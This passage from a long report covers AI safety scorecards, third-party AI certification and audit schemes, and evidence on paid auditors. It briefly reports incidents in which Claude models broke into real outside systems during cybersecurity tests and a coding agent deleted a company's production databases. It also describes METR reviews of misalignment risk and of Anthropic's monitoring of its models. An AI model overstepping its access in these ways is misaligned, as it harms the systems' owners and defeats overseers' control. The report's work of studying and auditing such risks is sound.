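Scorecard makers first decide which agents or developers to include. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidate agents, then kept those that could work with little supervision and that anyone could use without programming. Each agent also had to attract a lot of public interest or come from a prominent developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. They excluded agents built for a single field, such as those that only pay invoices.

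They then choose the criteria, gather evidence and turn it into a result. Some criteria leave little room for opinion, such as whether a developer pays outsiders who report security flaws. Others need expert judgement, such as whether the developer's plan for dangerous models is adequate. Developers can usually contribute or reply.

| | AI Agent Index | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
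|---|---|---|---|
| Newest edition | 2025 | Summer 2026 | December 2025 |
| Subjects | 30 agents | 9 companies | 13 companies |
| Criteria | 45 fields | 37 indicators | 100 indicators |
| Evidence | Public documents and demos | Public documents and a company survey | Reports written by the companies or the index team |
| Result | A description of each agent | Letter grades from seven experts | A score out of 100 |
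| Developer's part | Four weeks to correct the entry | May answer the survey | May write its own report |

The right of reply helps only if developers use it. In the AI Agent Index, 23 per cent of the companies responded, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues say more developers replied to the 2024 edition because it included many agents from academic groups. A company that doesn't reply may agree with its entry or may not have read it.

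### What developers disclose about 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields (56 per cent), compared with 8 per cent of the other fields, which cover matters such as price and features. Agents sold to businesses had the largest gaps, with no public information for 66 per cent of their safety fields, compared with 44 per cent for chat-based agents.

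General safety policies were easier to find than test results. Half the agents had a published safety framework, but developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

Staufer and colleagues say in one place that only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system and its safety tests. They list ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but elsewhere they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The counts may differ because a model's system card can also cover agents. For Claude Code's safety tests, the paper cites the system card of the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents. Whether Claude Code has its own safety document depends on whether that section counts. This matters to a buyer because,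 as Gringras found, the software around a model can change its safety scores.

Seven of the researchers filled in the index. Each covered the same fields for every agent, so that one person applied the same standard to a given field throughout. At least one other person reviewed each entry. The researchers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7 per cent, and settled them by discussion. They also had GPT-5.2 search the web for possible errors, then reviewed its suggestions by hand. They wrote "None found" where they could find no information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something didn't exist.

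These checks make it more likely that the entries match the developers' documents, but they can't show that the documents are true, because nobody tested the agents. The 2.7 per cent may also understate how often experts would disagree because, as with the Agent Incident Registry, the second person checked entries someone else had already filled in.

The number of completed fields is also not a safety score, because one of the eight safety fields is for known incidents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight, and its incident field records a cyber espionage campaign that used AI. Manus had information in only one, presumably the incident field, since it is also on the list of agents with known incidents or security concerns.

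### Grades for nine companies

For the AI Safety Index, seven volunteer experts read a file of evidence on each company and graded the company in six areas. The grades convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The table shows the overall results and the grades in three of the areas. "Existential safety" concerns the most extreme risks, including loss of control over AI.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Current harms | Information sharing | Existential safety |
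|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | D- | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

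Some of the changes since winter are smaller than they look. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but it missed the C+ cutoff of 2.3 by only 0.02. If all seven experts graded all six areas and every grade had equal weight, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have restored the C+. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth by improving one step, from D to D+. xAI's decline was larger. It must have lost at least 0.35 points, because a D starts at 1.0.

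The evidence changes between editions too. When the winter edition came out, Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. A company's answers can affect its grade even if it has changed nothing else. The number of companies has also grown, from six in the first edition in 2024 to eight in winter 2025 and nine in summer 2026, so a company's rank can change because others have been added.

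### Why the average transparency score fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers how a company builds its main model, how the model works, and how people use it. In the first edition, in 2023, the top scorers among the ten companies got between 47 and 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The eight companies that appeared in both that edition and the next gained 19 points on average. The software company TinyFish notes in its newsletter that the average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

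TinyFish says the researchers see the 18-point drop in the average score as a real deterioration. Some of it probably is, but they also changed the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. xAI and Midjourney got only 14 points each, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes as among the lowest scores in the index's history. Without those two companies, the average would have been about 45, so they account for roughly five of the 18 points. To measure the real decline, the team would have to score the same companies' disclosures from both years against the same indicators.

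Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that wrote their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company writing its own report knows where its information is and can add unpublished facts, while the team may miss something.

Independence can be difficult in such a small field. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that they had already finalised all the scores, that he left the project at that point, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. A custodian should expect the same openness in every scorecard it lists.

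### Promises that companies withdraw

The AI Safety Index also tracks whether companies keep their published safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The reviewers call this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

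A company can technically avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it before having to act on it. Suppose a developer promises in January to pause if its model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. It deletes the promise in May, and in June a test shows that the model can carry out the attack. Comparing the developer's conduct in June with its policy in June would show no violation. A tracker therefore needs a dated copy of every version of a policy, and separate labels for kept, broken, changed, withdrawn and not-yet-tested promises.

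Companies may have good reasons for changing a safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange about the third version of Anthropic's safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that it gives up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A policy written before anyone has seen the models it covers probably needs revision, but a promise is of limited use to outsiders if the company can revise it just when it becomes hard to keep. The record should show the company's reason next to the change so that readers can judge it.

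### What a grade can tell a buyer

None of these scorecards tests how often an agent causes harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. The amount a company publishes about an agent doesn't establish whether the agent is safe.

Openness can even make a company look worse, as it can with incident reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. If a rival has kept a similar failure secret, reviewers can mark the rival down only for disclosing too little. The theory of disclosure suggests that buyers should be suspicious of blanks in a scorecard.

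The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. In the AI Safety Index, Meta comes fourth overall, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have better grades for current harms. An index based only on current harms and information sharing would put both ahead of Meta. The reviewers also criticised companies for working with the military. Such work may matter a great deal to a citizen, but it doesn't help a bookkeeper predict whether an agent will pay a fraudulent invoice.

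The Future of Life Institute says it aims to make companies' practices visible and comparable, and so put pressure on their reputations. When the first edition of its scorecard came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was not to shame anybody, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes an IEEE Spectrum article. Staufer and colleagues warn that their index may miss tests that companies keep private, and that developers could quote it selectively to make weak safety measures look respectable. They see the gaps as a sign that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that governments may need to require it.

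This is a reasonable defence of the scorecards, but it doesn't justify every use of them. If a safety record showed only "Anthropic: C+", buyers could easily take the grade as a rating of Anthropic's agents. The custodian should show the grades for each area and explain what evidence the reviewers had.

### When scorecards rate the same companies

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Both indexes put xAI near the bottom overall, but they differ on how open it is. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points in December 2025, which Stanford HAI attributed to a complete lack of information about its training data, its model's risks and its efforts to reduce them. In July 2026, the AI Safety Index gave xAI a D for information sharing, the same grade as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and a step above DeepSeek and Mistral.

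The seven months between the two indexes may explain some of the difference, since xAI could have published more in that time. The indexes also use different criteria. The transparency index gives credit for information about training data and environmental impact, which the AI Safety Index's panel may care about less than a company's safety tests.

Anthropic had the highest grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index, but it was one of the companies that did not write their own report for the transparency index. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote their own, though all three had lower grades for information sharing. A company may cooperate with one set of graders and not another, so a custodian shouldn't treat taking part in a scorecard as a general measure of openness.

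The AI Agent Index has no ranking, but Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. The first three also lead the AI Safety Index. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups of researchers relied largely on documents that the companies published, so a misleading system card could cause the same error in both assessments.

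### A review with access to unpublished evidence

Reviewers who see private material can check some of what companies leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues claim by claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

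Three members of the testing organisation METR reviewed the internal version of this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's training and safeguards worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

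The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall verdict stayed at "low", but it now depended more on the models' limited abilities, which matters for judging whether it will hold for the next model. A panel that read only the public report could have given Anthropic more credit for its monitoring.

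Reviewers with access don't always find a problem of this kind. In March 2026, METR had also seen the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved the report in places.

The October review was fairly light, and the reviewers saw only the report, not the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. That month Anthropic began to offer METR much more access. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026) reports that six METR staff got nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company gave up its veto over their risk analysis.

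METR's next reviews, in November, considered whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company had told the public that AI made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its report, the company put its central estimate just under two but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

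However, readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

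Preparing for an outside review can also expose problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed some that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A scorecard based on public documents couldn't have revealed the fourth incident, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it.

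Reviews like these take far more work than a scorecard and cover one company at a time, so they can't replace a comparison of nine companies. A custodian could attach them to the scorecards' grades as separate entries. Each entry should list what the reviewers saw, who paid them, whether the company could veto or edit the review, and what the company removed.

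## Field studies and cases of certification

METR's reviewers could describe what they had read and what Anthropic had removed, but the reader of a certificate usually learns only that an assessor was satisfied. Even the honest certifier in Lizzeri's model might prefer to reveal no more than that. Real assessors usually depend on fees from the organisations they assess, and field evidence from factories and websites shows how much less reliable this can make their verdicts.

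### From the standard to the reader

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, depends on several organisations. An international standards body writes the requirements. A national accreditor, such as ANAB in the United States or NABCB in India, decides which assessors, called certification bodies, are fit to check developers against those requirements. The developer pays a certification body for the assessment and shows the certificate to buyers.

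Accreditors check assessors against a separate set of rules. For ISO/IEC 42001, these rules cover conflicts of interest, auditors' competence and what assessors make public, as iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) lists threats to an assessor's impartiality, including its ownership, its finances and commissions for bringing in new clients. Accreditation means that someone has evaluated the assessor's expertise and procedures, as Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* explains. The accreditor has not necessarily repeated the work behind each certificate.

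A certificate can mislead because of a mistake by anyone involved. The standard may require too little, or the assessor may skip tests. The developer may submit only its safest agent, or change the agent a week after certification. A buyer can also misread an accurate certificate, most easily by mistaking an audit of a company's management for a test of its product.

In a management audit, the assessor looks at how an organisation works. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes two stages. One covers the management system's documents and design, and the other covers how well the system operates. For the invoice agent in the earlier example, the assessor might read the developer's procedure for releasing updates, pick a few recent updates, and check whether staff followed it. If the procedure requires a fraud test that any agent would pass,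 the developer can follow it and still release a dangerous agent.

In a product test, the assessor would send the agent fraudulent invoices and count how many it paid. This is closer to what the bookkeeper wants to know, but the result applies only to the version tested. A good management audit is also some evidence about later versions, provided the developer keeps following its procedures.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

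The best evidence on paid assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the state's pollution board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to ban auditors who filed false reports.

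The safeguards had little effect. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the pollution board. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for the new rules, which ran for two years:

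- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

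Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
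| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, 73 per cent of auditors' readings for particles in smoke fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings did. The auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to pass without looking too good. This became less common under the new rules but didn't stop, with 39 per cent of auditors' readings in that range against 14 per cent of the colleges'.

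Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one, where the factory didn't choose and pay them. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors signing up for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules; when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, it shrank to 0.11. The share of factories' readings within the limit hardly rose. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, which makes sense because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. It could cut off a factory's electricity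 or water, and had done so to about one in ten of these factories in the year before the experiment.

The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues did see reported pollution jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, factories would still look for a lenient auditor, even if some lenient auditors got caught.

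### How much of this applies to AI assessors

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The conflict of interest is much the same for AI, since a developer that picks and pays its assessor can hire a different one the next year, but the remedies are harder to copy.

Repeat checks probably transfer best to AI agents. If a custodian rechecks a random 20 per cent of certificates, an assessor who signs ten false ones has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The checkers need the version of the agent that the assessor tested, so the developer would have to keep a copy. They also need a result they can measure again. Two teams that put a probe in the same chimney should get similar readings, and so should two teams that run the same 500 fraudulent invoices through the same agent. But if an assessor has judged a developer's risk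 plan "adequate", a second assessor may honestly disagree.

Random assignment requires enough audit firms to choose from. Gujarat had 42 working in the study's first year, whereas only a few firms audit AI agents against AIUC-1. Those few may also sell other services to the same developers, and assigning one audit at random wouldn't remove their interest in keeping that business.

In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the money for central payment. A permanent scheme could instead collect a levy from all certified developers, who would still bear the cost but couldn't reward a particular assessor.

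The largest difference is that Gujarat's audits were compulsory. Factories faced closure for failing to submit one, although roughly three in ten of those in the study still didn't in a given year. An AI developer that disliked its assigned assessor could give up a voluntary certificate, unless big customers, insurers or the law required it. The factories cut pollution because a bad report could lead to a penalty, so more honest AI certification would make agents safer only if someone acted on bad results.

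### Seals on websites

Voluntary certificates can attract the wrong applicants. In the 2000s, shopping sites and other businesses displayed seals from TRUSTe, a company that certified how websites handled personal data. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after he allowed for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type.

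Edelman's explanation is that an untrustworthy site has more to gain from a seal than a site people already trust does. If the check is weak, the sites that seek and get the seal will be worse than average. A stricter check should reduce the problem, and BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

He discloses in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also rated somewhat different things from those TRUSTe certified, so it could mark down a site that kept its promises about personal data for doing something else. Most sites with the seal passed SiteAdvisor's checks, but a visitor who took the seal as a sign of a safer site would have been wrong on average.

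TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study. It said that its process was rigorous, that 12 per cent of applicants on average did not earn certification, and that every site it certified had to make changes first. These claims could all be true without contradicting Edelman, because a rejection rate means little unless the reader knows who applied. Suppose 1,000 sites apply, 150 of them untrustworthy, and the certifier rejects 120, including 100 of the untrustworthy ones. It has caught two-thirds of the untrustworthy applicants, but 50 of the 880 certified sites, or 5.7 per cent, are untrustworthy.

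In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified sites every year but had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of presenting itself as a non-profit after it had become a for-profit company. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said the missed reviews were fewer than 10 per cent of the total.

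SecurityWeek's *TRUSTe to Pay $200,000 Under Agreement With FTC on Privacy Seal Program* reports a payment of less than $200 for each missed review. A thorough review could easily cost more. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, also forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. The settlement doesn't confirm Edelman's findings, because the complaint was about missed reviews rather than bad sites. But nobody could have known from the seal that a site's yearly review had been missed.

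### The allegations against Delve

A 2026 case concerns what happens between the client and the assessor. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates and reports. Its customers most often want a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' body, governs these reports and requires the accountants to be independent, so they can't set up the controls they examine or let the client write their conclusions.

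In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of "fake compliance". The writer had worked with employees of other customers after an email told several hundred of them that Delve had exposed their audit reports in a public spreadsheet. DeepDelver's main allegations are:

- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and audit firms then signed the reports.
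- Delve's software offered customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had not taken place.
- Customers could publish a page listing their security measures before they had done any work, and more than half of the listed measures were not in place.

The most widely repeated figure, which the news site Analytics Drift attributes to DeepDelver, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8 per cent identical, including the same grammatical errors. Honest reports from one firm would also share a lot of standard wording, so the figure matters most if the identical passages include what the auditors tested and found at each company. The shared errors suggest a common template, but they don't show who filled it in or whether anyone carried out the tests.

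DeepDelver's account of the price is also worth comparing with the Gujarat audits. DeepDelver alleges that Delve cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with another certificate and a 200-hour security test included. Even if the whole fee had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver also says their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because nobody had time to rewrite them. That admission makes DeepDelver harder to rely on as a witness, but it also illustrates why a customer might not complain about an easy audit.

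Delve denied wrongdoing and said it was an automation platform and that independent auditors issue the final reports, according to Analytics Drift. That reply addresses only who signs the reports, not DeepDelver's complaint about who wrote them and whether the signers checked anything.

The startup accelerator Y Combinator, an important backer of Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* still described the allegations as contested at that point. An accelerator can end a relationship without proving fraud, so Y Combinator's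 decision doesn't settle what happened in the audits. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence because they should show what the auditors tested, when, and on which systems.

A custodian faced with such a case could label the hundreds of certificates "disputed", link to the accusation and the reply, and ask the audit firms for evidence by a fixed date. It shouldn't delete the certificates because of an anonymous post, but leaving them unmarked would mislead buyers. It could also look for warning signs before anyone complains, by comparing the text of an assessor's reports and recording how many clients that assessor has failed.

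### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

Two schemes already issue certificates for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | A particular agent and the controls around it | An organisation's system for managing AI |
| How often | Yearly audit, with technical tests at least every quarter | Two-stage audit for a three-year certificate, with yearly surveillance |
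| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The developer | The organisation seeking the certificate |
| What outsiders can see | Companies' announcements and a mark in a public registry | Usually the certificate, but not the audit report |
| How many certificates | At least seven companies have announced or listed one | Many separate bodies issue them, so there is no single issuer's total |

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to *axigetik*, a listing on Amazon's marketplace by the consultancy Cabahu. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says that the auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent is then tested with thousands of hostile prompts. The voice company ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

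The testing is substantial, at about 417 tests per category if spread evenly. An agent that passed all 417 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.7 per cent in that category, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The calculation also assumes the test prompts are typical of what the agent will meet in use, which they may not be.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides which system to submit and how much of it the audit covers. The accounting firm KPMG announced its certificate and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's staff by voice, according to CFO Dive. Clients can't infer anything from it about KPMG's other agents. A KPMG representative said that certification doesn't eliminate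 risk.

Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC has many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit rating agencies that take fees from the companies they rate, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

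The outside bodies involved in AIUC-1 often have more than one role. The Cloud Security Alliance helped to develop the standard and also runs the registry that displays the AIUC-1 mark. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, for example, shows the mark for a maker of customer service agents. Schellman was the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1 and the first body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. If a developer holds both certificates, the same firm may have done both audits, so readers should check before counting them as two independent opinions.

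More assessors are entering the market. The British standards company BSI offers an agent certificate that combines hostile testing with an audit (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering a certification that covers the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's involvement could answer part of Zeltser's objection if the organization gains real power over the auditors and uses it. It has experience with this problem from SOC 2, where it has issued guidance asking accountants who review other firms' work to look for risks to quality (Journal of Accountancy).

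### Licensed verifiers and graded audits

Some proposals would have governments license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers against goals set in law. Governments could revoke the licences of careless verifiers. Developers that passed might receive a benefit such as partial protection from lawsuits.

The licence would give verifiers something to lose. Gujarat's auditors also had something to lose on paper, but their system lacked regular rechecking that would expose lenient auditors. If developers could choose among verifiers, the verifiers would still compete to be lenient. Legal protection makes leniency worse for other people, because someone harmed by a badly checked agent could find it harder to get compensation. A government that grants such protection should therefore pay for random rechecks and assign the verifiers itself.

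Other proposals grade audits of frontier developers, the companies with the most advanced models, by how deeply the auditors can investigate. A low level might mean a short review based mainly on information the company provides, and a high level continuous access to systems and staff, with checks designed to catch deliberate deception. METR's reviews of Anthropic cover part of this range. Unpublished evidence affected the reviewers' conclusions, which suggests why a buyer would want to know an audit's level.

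Buyers may wrongly read "level 3" as "safer than level 1". A developer could pass a shallow audit and fail a deep one, or give auditors full access and have them find serious problems. The custodian should therefore show the level and the verdict in separate fields. Both kinds of proposal leave practical choices to whoever sets up the scheme, including the fee, the interval between audits and how much the auditors publish.

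### What insurers add

Unlike an ordinary assessor, an insurer risks its own money if an agent fails. AIUC's founders cite this in response to criticism of their company's many roles, arguing that certifying bad agents would lead to claims against its own insurance. The argument holds only for agents whose owners buy that insurance. If a developer takes the certificate but no policy, AIUC risks little except its reputation by being lenient.

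Insurers can also demand precautions, such as a person's approval for large payments, and charge more if a customer refuses. Their claims files could be valuable to a safety record because insurers know how many customers they cover and how many of them claimed, while an incident registry counts only failures that became public. But insurers may prefer to keep this information from competitors, and customers don't claim for every failure.

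Insurers are still working out what they cover. They have spent years defining a hack, and AI agents now complicate that definition, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS. Salangsang (2026) uses the case to urge security managers to question their insurers in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* A policy that pays only for break-ins by outsiders may not cover damage by an agent the company itself installed.

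An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent damage above the policy's limit. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage to strangers, and its developer has cover for $10 million. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1,000. A precaution that removes the risk for $20,000 a year would be worthwhile for the public, but the insurer would lose money by paying for it. The insurer's calculation also leaves out harms that nobody can value in money or trace to the agent.

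An insurer can also protect itself without making anything safer, by excluding a type of loss or raising the premium. Its main worry may be that many customers whose agents share a model will claim at once, and it may respond by covering fewer such customers. A custodian can list insurance as a sign that an insurer was willing to take on part of the risk, but should also state the coverage limit and the main exclusions.

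### What a certificate entry should contain

A certificate should expire unless it is renewed. TRUSTe's seal stayed up when nobody did the yearly review. A custodian could prevent this by marking an entry "lapsed" on the day a review is due, unless the assessor has filed a signed renewal. A material change to the agent should suspend the certificate, as it would a benchmark score, until the assessor confirms that the certificate still applies.

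The record should explain a withdrawal in as much detail as an approval, because "withdrawn" could mean that the developer stopped paying, that the agent failed a retest, or that the assessor lost its accreditation. If an assessor loses its accreditation for false reports, the custodian should also mark that assessor's other certificates for recheck. The entry should stay visible after withdrawal, because a buyer who relied on it may need to know that the certificate was withdrawn.

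The example column is for the invoice agent, with invented details.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agent or organisation, with the exact version, model, prompt and tools for an agent | Invoice agent 3.1, with its manifest hash |
| Standard | Name, edition, and whether it covers management, the product or both | Agent standard, second-quarter edition; product and controls |
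| Scope | Functions and places of use that the assessor examined, and those left out | Reading invoices; payments above $10,000 left out |
| Assessor | Who did the work, who accredited them, and for how long they have worked for this client | Firm A, third year |
| Money and ties | Who chose and paid the assessor, and any consulting, software or insurance links | Developer chose and paid; insurer owns the testing company |
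| Work done | Documents read, tests run by the assessor, and evidence supplied by the client | 600 fraud tests; logs selected by the developer |
| Results | Failures and exceptions as well as the verdict, with the full report or its hash | Pass; nine fraudulent invoices paid |
| Recheck | Whether another party repeated any of the work, and what it found | 60 tests repeated, same results |
| Assessor's history | Number of clients passed, failed and later withdrawn | 48 passed, 5 failed, 2 withdrawn |
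| Dates | Period examined, issue, latest retest, next review and expiry | Issued 1 March; retest due 1 June |
| Conditions | Changes that suspend the certificate | New model, prompt or payment tool |
| Status | Valid, disputed, suspended, lapsed or withdrawn, with the date, the reason and who decided | Suspended on 14 May, when version 3.2 replaced the model |

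## Who keeps shared safety registers, and how they have fared

A certificate can be marked "lapsed" only if a custodian is still maintaining the record when the review falls due, which may be years after the record's founders have left. Aviation, software security and medicine have had shared safety registers for decades, and their histories show how distrust of the custodian or a shortage of money affects a register.

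### The near miss before the crash

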